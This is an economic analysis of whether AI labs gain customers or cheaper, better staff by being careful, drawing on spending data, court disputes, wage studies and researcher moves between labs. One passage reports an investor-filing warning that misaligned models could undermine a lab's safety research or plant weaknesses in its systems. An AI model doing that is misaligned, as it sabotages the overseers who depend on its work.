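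Kharazian did not think quality alone explained why Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. He considered its coding tool, Claude Code, roughly comparable to OpenAI's Codex, which cost less and did better on some benchmarks. "Maybe it's culture," he wrote, noting that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had started using Claude after the backlash against OpenAI's military agreement. He suggested that the choice of lab might be becoming a sign of identity, like the message bubble colours that show iPhone users who has another brand of phone.

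His evidence for this is thin. Most of the purchases he was explaining came before the backlash, and engineers may value qualities in a coding tool that benchmarks do not measure. Anthropic's usage limits reflected a shortage of computing power as well as popularity. Even if he is right, a company that buys Claude because it is fashionable is not rewarding safety, and it may switch when fashions change.

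Two months later, after Anthropic had taken the lead, Kharazian gave three reasons to doubt that its lead would last. Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens, the chunks of text that labs charge for, so it has an incentive to steer them towards expensive models. Claude had recently suffered frequent outages and usage limits. And a model update had tripled the token cost of requests with an image. He also wrote that Codex did the same work for less and that switching cost very little. None of these warnings concerned third-party safety, although the outages were a failure of reliability, which businesses do pay for.

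The growth of xAI, which came last of the big five labs in all four public safety ratings, is stronger evidence that businesses do not greatly reward safety. Fewer than 2% of Ramp's customers paid xAI (now part of SpaceX and listed in the index as SpaceXAI) in February, soon after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. By October, 6.3% did. It started from a small base, but it grew fastest of the three labs that Kharazian now expects to compete for business customers. He credits a strong coding product and a popular AI agent, and sees no evidence that Elon Musk's politics will put businesses off.

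Chinese models, whose makers also got poor safety grades, have made less progress with businesses. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* roughly estimates the use of these models from how many businesses use platforms that offer many models, including Chinese and open-source ones. In June, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform, up from 4.5% in January, and 96.4% of those platform users also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Kharazian thinks the American labs have an advantage in trust. That advantage may be a kind of reward for safety, but it probably depends more on where companies want to send their data than on how carefully a lab tests for dangerous abilities.

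### The pressure to cut costs

The customers who matter most to the labs would also have to pay the largest premium, in dollars, for a safer one. In October, the median company in the top 1% of spenders spent $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company overall spent $16.32. For a firm with 100 employees, the 8% premium from the coffee experiment would add $81,600 a month at the higher spending rate and $131 at the lower one.

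Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes businesses that make a cheaper model the default for all their staff because it does most jobs well enough. Between March and early September, the average price they paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 to $0.68. Kharazian told Fortune (2026) that this was a "crack in the AI thesis", meaning the thesis that companies will keep paying more for the best models.

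Falling prices could also weaken the incentive Klein and Leffler described, which depends on prices well above cost. If AI becomes a commodity, labs will have less extra profit to lose, unless their costs fall as fast as their prices.

### What safeguards may have cost Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model on the market, in the summer of 2026. In July it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best model, made up 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on its models. These figures come from companies that use Ramp to manage their token spending, which are even more technical than Ramp's other customers.

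That August post blamed the price. Fable cost roughly $10 per million tokens, about twice as much as Sol. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), Kharazian gave a second reason on X the same month, a requirement to retain customers' data that he said regulators had imposed. Anthropic had told Fable's users that it had to keep their data for 30 days, and some had objected.

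The conflict between privacy and checks for misuse can affect sales to business customers, because a law firm or hospital may have promised its own clients confidentiality. The Financial Times, in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, attributes the retention rules to the Trump administration. If so, any lost sales resulted from a government requirement and are weak evidence of whether customers avoid a lab that chooses to be cautious.

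Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5, came out in late July without the retention requirement. West Virginia University (2026), in a newsletter about AI, reports that Opus 5 also cost half as much as Fable, did better on two benchmarks, and had safety filters that intervened about 85% less often. Opus 5 soon overtook Fable in business spending. This could be because retention and filters had put customers off, or because customers just wanted a cheaper or better model.

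A lab could separate these explanations by offering similar customers the same model at the same price, with and without retention. The existing figures give only a loose upper limit on retention's effect. Fable's share of spending at Anthropic was about 12 percentage points lower than Sol's share at OpenAI. Price, retention and filters together might account for that gap. Anthropic did not lose all of that money, because many customers who avoided Fable will have bought another Claude model instead.

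### Governments as customers

A government can punish a supplier in ways that other customers cannot. The $200 million contract Anthropic lost was worth only about 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk could cost it much more, because military contractors may also have to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

In March, a judge temporarily blocked the designation. Anthropic's share of businesses on Ramp rose by a record amount that month, and Kharazian wrote that businesses had "shrugged it off". Ramp's data is good evidence about start-ups and technology companies, but it leaves out many of the biggest firms, so it is poor evidence about the large defence contractors with the most to lose. The temporary block may also have reassured some customers.

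The courts have since issued conflicting rulings. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* says that a federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Nolan reports that the court found a violation of the company's First Amendment right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Both rulings can stand because the government had issued parallel designations under two laws. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in mid-November that the September ruling was still in force.

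The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is awkward for any lab that promises to restrict how customers use its models, because the lab needs some control over the models to enforce those restrictions. OpenAI's agreement also relies on the company's own safety software and staff, so a future administration could make a similar complaint about OpenAI.

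The government's hostility can also make a lab a less dependable supplier for its other customers. In June, the Commerce Department put export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, and the company disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The Financial Times says the restrictions were the main reason Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, and that growth has since recovered. A company that had built its software around Fable lost access through no fault of its own, which is a reason to keep a second supplier.

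Many individuals rewarded Anthropic for its refusal in the February dispute, the Pentagon punished it, and most businesses in Ramp's sample seem to have kept buying coding tools. Another lab considering similar limits would have to weigh a burst of new subscribers against losing a customer that can also restrict the lab's products.

### What Anthropic tells investors

American companies must warn investors about anything that might seriously harm the business. Anthropic's warnings take up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, while SpaceX's take up 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Lawyers include unlikely dangers to protect a company from lawsuits, so the length of the warnings does not show how likely any danger is.

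Anthropic warns that its models could improve too quickly for the company to add adequate safeguards, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". It also warns that misaligned models could undermine its safety research or introduce weaknesses into its systems. Anthropic relies on Claude to write much of its code, so this second risk gives it a commercial reason to work on controlling AI.

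Anthropic also presents the Pentagon dispute as a risk to its reputation. Nolan reports that the company warned the dispute could do significant harm however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or ask for extra protection in their contracts. In the prospectus that Reuters saw, Anthropic said it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions in February. The passages that Reuters and Nolan quote give no figure for those losses.

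Two of the warnings show why customers' reactions might not make a lab careful enough. Anthropic lists a serious incident involving any frontier AI as a risk, even if its own models did not cause it. A careful lab could therefore suffer for a rival's mistake, as other German carmakers did for Volkswagen's. Anthropic also says that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers often require customers to take precautions before covering a risk, so if they cannot cover this one, labs will face less pressure from insurers to prevent the most harmful accidents.

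## Whether workers accept less pay from firms with a mission

A lab that wins few extra customers by being careful might still save money on its staff. If people would rather work for a careful lab, it can pay them less than its rivals do, or hire better people for the same pay.

The size of this discount, or compensating wage differential, depends on how many people the firm needs. Suppose there are 1,000 equally able engineers and an ordinary firm pays $200,000 a year. A second firm does similar work but has a mission that some of the engineers admire. To work there, 100 would give up $40,000 a year, another 200 would give up $20,000 and another 300 would give up $5,000. The other 400 do not care about the mission.

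| Staff the mission firm needs | Discount it can get | Pay it must offer | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | $160,000 | $4 million |
| 300 | $20,000 | $180,000 | $6 million |
| 600 | $5,000 | $195,000 | $3 million |
| 700 | none | $200,000 | none |

If the firm pays everyone the same, it must pay enough to attract the least committed person it needs to hire, whom economists call the marginal worker. When the firm has 300 staff, the 100 keenest earn $20,000 more than they would have accepted. So we can learn little about how much a lab's mission saves on pay from the devotion of its most committed employees. The discount also tends to shrink as a firm grows, which matters for a company like Anthropic that already has 5,300 employees.

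The discount also shrinks when other firms copy the mission. If another firm with 300 jobs adopts it, the two firms need 600 people between them, and the discount falls from $20,000 to $5,000.

The mission firm could instead keep paying $200,000. Then 600 engineers would prefer to work there, and the firm could hire the best of them. A study of pay would find no discount, even though the firm was benefiting from its mission. A lab competing for the few people who might make a breakthrough would probably prefer better staff to lower salaries.

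In 2005 the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak published a model of how a mission affects effort. Employers often pay bonuses for effort they cannot easily observe, but someone who cares about the result needs a smaller bonus. Suppose an engineer would need $10,000 to make up for the effort of checking a piece of work thoroughly, but she values the result at $6,000 for its own sake. A bonus of just over $4,000 would persuade her to do it. At a firm whose mission means nothing to her, the bonus would have to be more than $10,000.

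Besley and Ghatak concluded that organisations work better when employers and staff share a mission, and that competition for staff helps match them. They also cautioned that people who joined for a mission may resist changes to it. Anthropic described a similar risk when it warned investors that such employees might leave.

### What job-seekers do when an employer sounds good

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two experiments on people who did not know they were in a study. The first used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Burbano asked 434 workers for the lowest payment they would accept, up to 30 cents, for a one-minute task. Those who had read about the employer's gifts to charity asked for an average of 14.0 cents, compared with 15.8 cents for the rest. This 11% difference falls just short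 of the usual standard of statistical significance.

Workers with perfect approval ratings reacted much more strongly. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers. The message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry jobs at a real start-up. Those who read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the others. A few very high bids account for much of the gap. When Burbano excluded the top and bottom 2% of bids and allowed for differences between the bidders, it fell to $33. The message also promised excellent service to customers, which may have influenced some bidders.

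The start-up gave the freelancers no evidence that it had done anything good. If AI researchers were as trusting, a lab could pay them less by overstating its commitment to safety. They are probably less trusting, since they have far more at stake and can ask people who work at the lab.

Self-interest may also explain part of the effect. In the first experiment, workers who took the charity message as a sign that the employer would treat its staff well asked for about 4 cents less than those who did not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a reputation for care could attract people who have no particular interest in protecting strangers.

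For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people replied. The researchers randomly offered them $11 or $15 an hour, and told some of them that the company served charities at cost, including projects to help underprivileged children get an education. The higher wage increased applications by about 32%, and the information about charities increased them by about 24%, or three-quarters as much.

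The company then hired 170 of the applicants to record details of street photographs, such as potholes and broken windows. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that those recruited with the charity message worked faster and more accurately, which cut the cost of each completed photograph by roughly 25%. They calculate that a company with more than 411 such workers could profitably spend $1 million a year on social responsibility, or about $2,400 per worker. The estimate depends on their statistical model of how people choose their hours and effort, but it is the best evidence that a mission can improve the quality of a firm's staff without lowering their pay.

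### Who cares most

In *Polarizing Corporations* (2024), Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues asked 1,206 users of a Brazilian job site to rate 20 invented job advertisements each. The site promised to use the ratings to recommend real jobs, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The advertisements varied at random in pay, benefits and mentions of the employer's environmental, social or governance (ESG) record. A good record raised people's interest as much as an extra 426 reais a month, about 10% of their average wage, but working from home raised it more.

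Some workers valued a good record much more than others. Colonnelli and colleagues estimate that it was worth about 15% of pay to skilled workers and 1.4% to unskilled ones. It mattered most to people who had degrees, were white, or described themselves as liberal or moderate, and had little or no effect on the rest. Their companion paper, *ESG Is the Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* (2025), found that job-seekers from different groups disagreed more about ESG than about any other benefit tested.

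AI researchers are highly educated, so they may be among the people who care most about a firm's good conduct. But while environmental practices clearly raised interest, statements about social practices or governance had no significant effect on average. The governance statements covered lobbying, bribery and whistleblowing, which are closer than recycling to people's concerns about AI labs. Rauter (2025) reports in *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* that governance appealed most to the highly educated, so the average may understate its value to researchers.

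Job-seekers also responded almost twice as strongly to a certificate from an outside body as to an employer's own description of its conduct. Public safety ratings of AI labs might therefore matter more in recruitment than they seem to matter to customers. However, none of the participants had to accept a job, and rating an advertisement highly does not show that someone would accept a lower salary.

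### Scientists who gave up pay to publish

Differences in ability that researchers cannot see can distort comparisons of real salaries. A star biologist might have two job offers, one for $90,000 from a firm that lets its scientists publish and one for $110,000 from a firm that does not. A less able biologist might be offered $70,000 by the first firm and $90,000 by the second. If the star chooses to publish and the other chooses the money, both earn $90,000. Anyone comparing their salaries would conclude that scientists give up no pay for the freedom to publish, although the star gave up $20,000 and the other biologist would have had to do the same.

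The bias can also go the other way. If less able people tend to work for charities, charities will pay less even if none of their employees accepted less than they could earn elsewhere. Burbano suggests that problems like this explain why comparisons of pay at nonprofits and ordinary companies have given mixed results.

Stern avoided the problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999, published in a journal in 2004) by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed 66 biologists who had received a total of 166 offers. Across the whole group, firms that allowed publishing offered about the same pay as those that did not. Among offers to the same biologist, however, firms that allowed publishing offered about 25% less.

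That is a large discount. Of these studies, this one is the closest to the market for AI researchers, because it covers highly trained people making a major career decision. But more than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen that did not. When Stern left out academic jobs, the discount was smaller and only marginally significant.

Publishing also benefits scientists by giving them credit for their discoveries. Stern allowed for differences in how much each job would help a person's career, and he attributes the discount to a taste for science. It shows that researchers will accept lower pay for work they find rewarding, which is different from accepting lower pay to protect the public.

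### The Swedish wage gap

In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) used records covering Sweden's private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 industries were, then compared pay in the top fifth with pay in the rest. They concentrated on men because the Swedish army had tested most of them for intelligence and other skills when they enlisted. This let the researchers compare men of similar measured ability in the same occupation.

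| Comparison | Lower pay in the more sustainable job |
|---|---|
| All men, by industry | 8.4% |
| Men who only ever worked in one kind of industry | 9.7% |
| The same men before and after changing kinds of industry | 5.1% |
| The same men around a mass layoff | 5.0% |
| Highest-rated firm in an industry against other firms | 4.1% |
| The same comparison of firms, following individual workers | 1.6% |

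Among men who switched between the two kinds of industry, the pay gap was about 5% whether the researchers followed each man over time or compared him with other men. Hidden differences in ability therefore seem to explain little of the gap for this group. This check can't be done for men who never switched, so their larger gap could come from stronger convictions or from other differences the tests missed.

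Krueger and colleagues also looked for other explanations. People in sustainable industries did not work shorter hours. Their pay rose a little faster than other people's, but after more than ten years with the same employer they still earned about 4% less.

An AI lab is more like a single firm competing within its industry than like a sustainable industry, so the last two rows of the table, which have the lowest estimates, are the most relevant. Industries that people considered socially responsible did not pay less, and those that people considered well governed paid about 4.7% more. These results and the weak response to social and governance practices in Brazil are a reason not to assume that a discount for environmental work applies to AI safety.

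A bad reputation may also raise what a firm has to pay. Firms paid workers about 1.5% more in years when bad news about their social, environmental or governance record damaged their reputation than they did in other years. Some of that could be extra pay for dealing with the crisis, but it fits the idea that people demand more money to work for a company they disapprove of.

### When good works backfire

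List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 workers for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021) and found that 20% more shirked their main task when the employer introduced a social-responsibility programme. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to behave worse in another way.

Other experiments found the opposite. Burbano (2019) reports in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* that a message about an employer's charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, especially those already inclined to help others. In the street-photograph experiment, reminders that the day's client was a charity also made people work faster and take fewer breaks, with no loss of accuracy. List co-wrote both that study and the one on shirking, so the conflict is unlikely to come from one team's enthusiasm or scepticism.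 The effect may depend on the task, or on whether people feel they are doing good themselves or that their employer has already done it for them.

Moral licensing would be a more serious problem at an AI lab than in data entry. A researcher who is confident that they work for the responsible company might feel less need to repeat a tedious safety test, so a strong sense of mission could make a lab less safe. None of these experiments tested anything like that.

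### How much of this applies to frontier labs

The evidence conflicts on whether the most valuable workers would accept the largest discounts. The best workers on Mechanical Turk and the skilled workers in Brazil responded most to an employer's good conduct. In Sweden, however, the pay gap fell from about 16% near the bottom of the pay scale to 3.3% near the top. This may be because people give up a similar amount of money whatever they earn. If workers near the top earned five times as much as those near the bottom, 3.3% of their pay would be about the same sum as 16% of the lower-paid workers' pay. Alternatively, firms may compete harder for people who are difficult to replace.

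In the Swedish data, the gap was largest among the least wealthy workers. This does not support the idea that very well-paid researchers would give up more because they would hardly miss the money. But few Swedes in the study can have earned anything like what a leading AI researcher does.

Even a small pay discount would save a frontier lab a lot of money. Suppose a lab with 5,300 employees pays them an average of $1 million a year, including shares. A discount of 3.3% would save it $33,000 per person, or about $175 million a year. A discount of less than 0.4% would save $20 million, as much as the lab in the earlier example saved on pay and recruitment by holding back a model for testing. But staff respond to a lab's general reputation, and a single round of tests might not change that reputation enough to affect pay.

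If a researcher would accept 3.3% less to work at a careful lab, a careless lab could win them over by beating the careful lab's offer by slightly more than that. On a $10 million offer, this is about $340,000, which a lab that badly wanted the researcher would probably pay. A mission is more likely to decide where someone works when the offers are close.

Shares make any pay discount hard to measure. Suppose a careful lab offers a researcher $500,000 in salary and shares worth $500,000, while another company offers $1.5 million in cash. A researcher who expects the shares to double in value thinks the two offers are worth the same, even though accepting the first looks like giving up $500,000 for the mission. Many people who believe in a lab's mission probably also believe that the lab will succeed, so even the researcher may not know which belief led them to accept.

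The mission that attracts workers may differ from what outsiders mean by safety. Many people at frontier labs think AI is most likely to turn out well if their own lab builds it first. They may also want to work with the best models, the most computing power and the most talented colleagues, much as Stern's biologists wanted to publish. A lab that slowed down to be careful could lose some of its appeal to people who would otherwise accept less pay. On this view, the leading lab can pay less even if it isn't the most careful.

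In Besley and Ghatak's model, several labs can also benefit from having different missions. One researcher might accept less pay to work on controlling AI, and another might accept less to release models that anyone can download. Each lab would then have staff who are more motivated, but none would gain much of an advantage over the others. This sorting could also leave a careless lab with fewer employees who object to its carelessness.

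Very high pay might change who applies. Colonnelli and colleagues mention two studies that reached different conclusions. In Mexico, higher wages for civil service jobs attracted applicants who were more capable and more motivated to serve the public. In Uganda, larger financial incentives put off the most public-spirited applicants for a charity's jobs. A lab that raises its pay to keep up with rivals could therefore attract researchers who are more capable but less committed, although neither study involved salaries close to a frontier lab's.

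Stern's method would be a good way to measure how much pay AI researchers will give up to work at a more careful lab. It would require data on people who had offers from two or more labs at the same time, including the full value of each offer and what each person expected the shares to be worth. An analyst could then compare each person's offers from labs they considered more and less careful, adjusting for how advanced each lab's models were. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Some candidates would have to reveal confidential terms, but the labs' own recruiters must already know many of them.

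## Where AI researchers go and why

Researchers' job offers are mostly secret, but where they end up working is public. Two companies have used LinkedIn profiles and other public information to track who joins and leaves the frontier labs and where the leavers go. Anthropic, which has the highest public safety ratings, does well on all these measures. But its staff had good reasons besides safety to join and stay, including shares that made many of them rich.

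### Who stays and who leaves

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn, measured the share of each lab's hires who were still there two years later. It was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at the same rate in both years, about 11% leave Anthropic each year, 12% leave DeepMind, 18% leave OpenAI and 20% leave Meta.

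These figures only partly match the labs' safety reputations. DeepMind kept almost as many people as Anthropic, although safety raters later put it clearly behind. Its contracts may have helped. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) says that DeepMind reportedly makes some researchers wait six to 12 months, on full pay, before they can join a rival. Meta's figure covers the whole company, because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page, and presumably includes people who lost their jobs in the mass layoffs of 2022 and 2023.

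Zeki Data, a British company, has more recent figures on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

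Meta attracted one and a half times as many departing DeepMind researchers as OpenAI did, and nearly as many as Anthropic, although Meta's safety grades are well below OpenAI's. This doesn't fit well with the idea that researchers seek out careful labs.

### How growth inflates the ratios

A fast-growing lab hires many people for each one who leaves, whether or not its staff are happy. Suppose two labs each lose 10% of their researchers a year. One grows by 20%, so for every 100 researchers it has to hire 30, or three for each departure. The other grows by 150% and has to hire 160, or 16 for each departure. In general,

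**arrivals per departure = 1 + growth rate ÷ departure rate**

According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. With these growth rates, the formula gives the departure rates in the table. The fourth row divides the same departures by the average number of staff over the year, because both labs grew so much during it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
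|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per departure, 2025 | 22 | 5.7 |
| Yearly growth | 152% | 97% |
| Implied departures, share of staff at start of year | 7% | 21% |
| Implied departures, share of average staff | 4% | 14% |
| Yearly departures implied by SignalFire's retention figures | 11% | 18% |

If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic but lost people at its actual rate, its ratio would have been about 8. Growth therefore explains only part of the difference between 5.7 and 22.

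However, the ratios are for 2025, while the growth rates seem to be averages since 2022, and companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger. If OpenAI's research staff grew by only 50% in 2025, its implied departure rate would be about 11%. Anthropic's growth may also have slowed, which would lower its implied departure rate.

The gap in departures is probably real, since SignalFire found one with a different method in an earlier period. It could be due more to OpenAI losing unusually many people than to Anthropic losing unusually few. SignalFire (2026) puts yearly turnover among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%, which is close to its earlier figures for Anthropic and DeepMind and about half its figure for OpenAI. OpenAI also went through a crisis in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days.

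If safety explained even a quarter of the 14-point gap between the implied annual departure rates of 7% and 21%, it would prevent about 35 departures a year for every 1,000 researchers at a lab. But neither company's data shows the true fraction, which could be zero.

### Eight to one

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Growth does less to explain these figures. If researchers had no preference between two labs, the number moving in each direction would depend on the size of the lab they left and how many people the other lab was hiring. The ratio would then be

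**hires per existing employee at Anthropic ÷ hires per existing employee at OpenAI**

By Zeki's figures, Anthropic hired about 159 people a year for every 100 employees, and OpenAI about 118, so the ratio would be about 1.35 to 1. This estimate is rough and based on a different period, but SignalFire's ratio of 8 to 1 is far higher. Engineers who were willing to move seem to have preferred Anthropic. However, SignalFire does not give the number of moves, and a ratio based on a few dozen people could change quickly.

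SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible working, open intellectual debate and Claude's popularity with developers, and does not list safety among the reasons. Nolan's 2025 article adds that Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have attracted some top engineers, but the only example it gives is Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI.

### Money, momentum and colleagues

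Three current and two former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the recent departures: large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, sinking morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock-market listing. None of these reasons is about safety. Fortune (2026) separately describes a public fight between DeepMind and its staff over defence contracts, but models were delayed and famous colleagues left in the same year, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the departures.

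Meta's hiring in 2025 showed that money can draw researchers away from other labs. While Meta was building a new "superintelligence" team, Sam Altman said it had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that any such offers were for a few senior people. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows*, a machine-compiled list of about 50 moves reported in the press, includes 14 from OpenAI to Meta, more than for any other route. The list is rough and covers only people who make the news, but those are the people labs compete for hardest.

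Money was less effective at keeping researchers than at recruiting them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, and that top researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Some expect AI to automate much of their work soon, which is a reason to earn as much as possible now.

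Departures from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, show how little some of these moves have to do with safety. Four of its co-founders left within a year. Lilian Weng, who had led safety research at OpenAI, said that being a co-founder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused job. She then reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve future AI, which many safety researchers consider especially dangerous. According to Keenable, Barret Zoph left for OpenAI and moved to DeepMind seven months later, while Luke Metz went to OpenAI and then Meta. It is hard to tell from these moves which lab any of them considered safest.

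Limits on publishing may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. In 2025 it reportedly introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that DeepMind's staffing figures worsened at about the same time. For someone who values publishing as much as Stern's biologists did, the new rules would be equivalent to a pay cut. When Nicholas Carlini left DeepMind for Anthropic, he wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that Google had once been by far the best place to do research "in an open environment", but that a lot had changed.

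Carlini studies how to attack and defend AI models, so it is hard to tell whether he moved out of professional interest or conscience. A lab that invests heavily in safety research will attract safety researchers, just as a hospital with a good heart unit attracts heart surgeons. This still rewards the lab for doing the research, but it doesn't help the lab hire the much larger number of people who work on making models more capable.

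Researchers also follow their colleagues. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon joined him. When researchers move together, one person's preference can look like several. This may have mattered even more at OpenAI, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and many who stayed at OpenAI probably had friends among them.

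### People who named safety or ethics

Some researchers have said publicly that they left a lab because of its conduct. The table lists nine people who gave safety or ethics as a reason for leaving or for taking their next job.

| Person | Left | Stated reason | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost confidence that it would act responsibly | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit |
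| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Wanted to focus on alignment, but did not blame OpenAI | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Difficulty of letting values govern actions | Hoped to study poetry |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI, March 2026 | Pentagon agreement | Unclear |
| Alex Turner | DeepMind, by July 2026 | Pentagon agreement | Unclear |
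| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Race to build superintelligence | Left the industry |
| Andreas Kirsch | DeepMind, October 2026 | Weak oversight of military AI and future superintelligence | Unclear |
| Sofia Liguori | DeepMind, October 2026 | Military contracts | Unclear |

Only Leike and Schulman clearly moved to a rival lab out of concern about safety, and Schulman left Anthropic after about six months. Ilya Sutskever, who ran OpenAI's long-term safety team with Leike, left the same week as Leike but said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. He founded Safe Superintelligence, and Meta hired away its chief executive a year later.

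The resignations in 2026 were mostly over military work. Kalinowski, who ran hardware and robotics operations at OpenAI and was not a researcher, said that surveillance without a judge's oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (The Decoder, 2026). *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) describes a Google director who left in June over the company's Pentagon contracts. Turner, a safety researcher, had spent months urging Google to set stronger limits, according to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala). His own account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes fighting the deal from inside the company.

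Anyone who leaves DeepMind for this reason has few places to go. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI, among the companies with similar contracts. Anthropic, the obvious alternative, also wanted to keep working with the military, with two exceptions.

Some of those who resigned object to more than their employer's latest contract. Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on making electricity grids more efficient. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she called racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea". A person with that view has little reason to join any frontier lab.

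Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He then left the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), so no safer lab gained a researcher when he left Anthropic.

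Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's criticism and stayed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. So fear of AI can lead one person to quit and another to stay at the lab they consider least dangerous. If most worried researchers decide to stay, Anthropic gets committed staff partly because they fear AI, but it would keep that advantage only as long as they believed its rivals were worse.

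Public resignations are a poor guide to how common such motives are. Some people who leave over safety will keep quiet because of their contracts. When Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, though the company later let former employees keep theirs. Liguori told the BBC that she is, in principle, barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life. People who leave for more money, on the other hand, rarely announce that reason publicly.

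Most people stay in their jobs even when they object to something their employer does. About 600 Google employees reportedly opposed the Pentagon agreement. Even if 30 of them had resigned, 95% would have remained.

### What researchers say they would refuse

In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons, only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

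The survey combined resigning with threatening to resign, though a threat is much easier to make. Only 17% of the invited researchers took part, and they were more likely than the others to work at universities, where the question would seldom come up. Google's 2026 contract was also a weaker test than the one in the survey. It allows any lawful government purpose but states that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Some researchers who would refuse to build a weapon may find that acceptable.

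Zhang and colleagues also asked how much people trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft did relatively well, and Facebook came last among the American technology companies. Six years later, Facebook's parent company, Meta, was hiring some of the most sought-after researchers in the world. These recruits may not have shared the general distrust, or the pay may have outweighed it.

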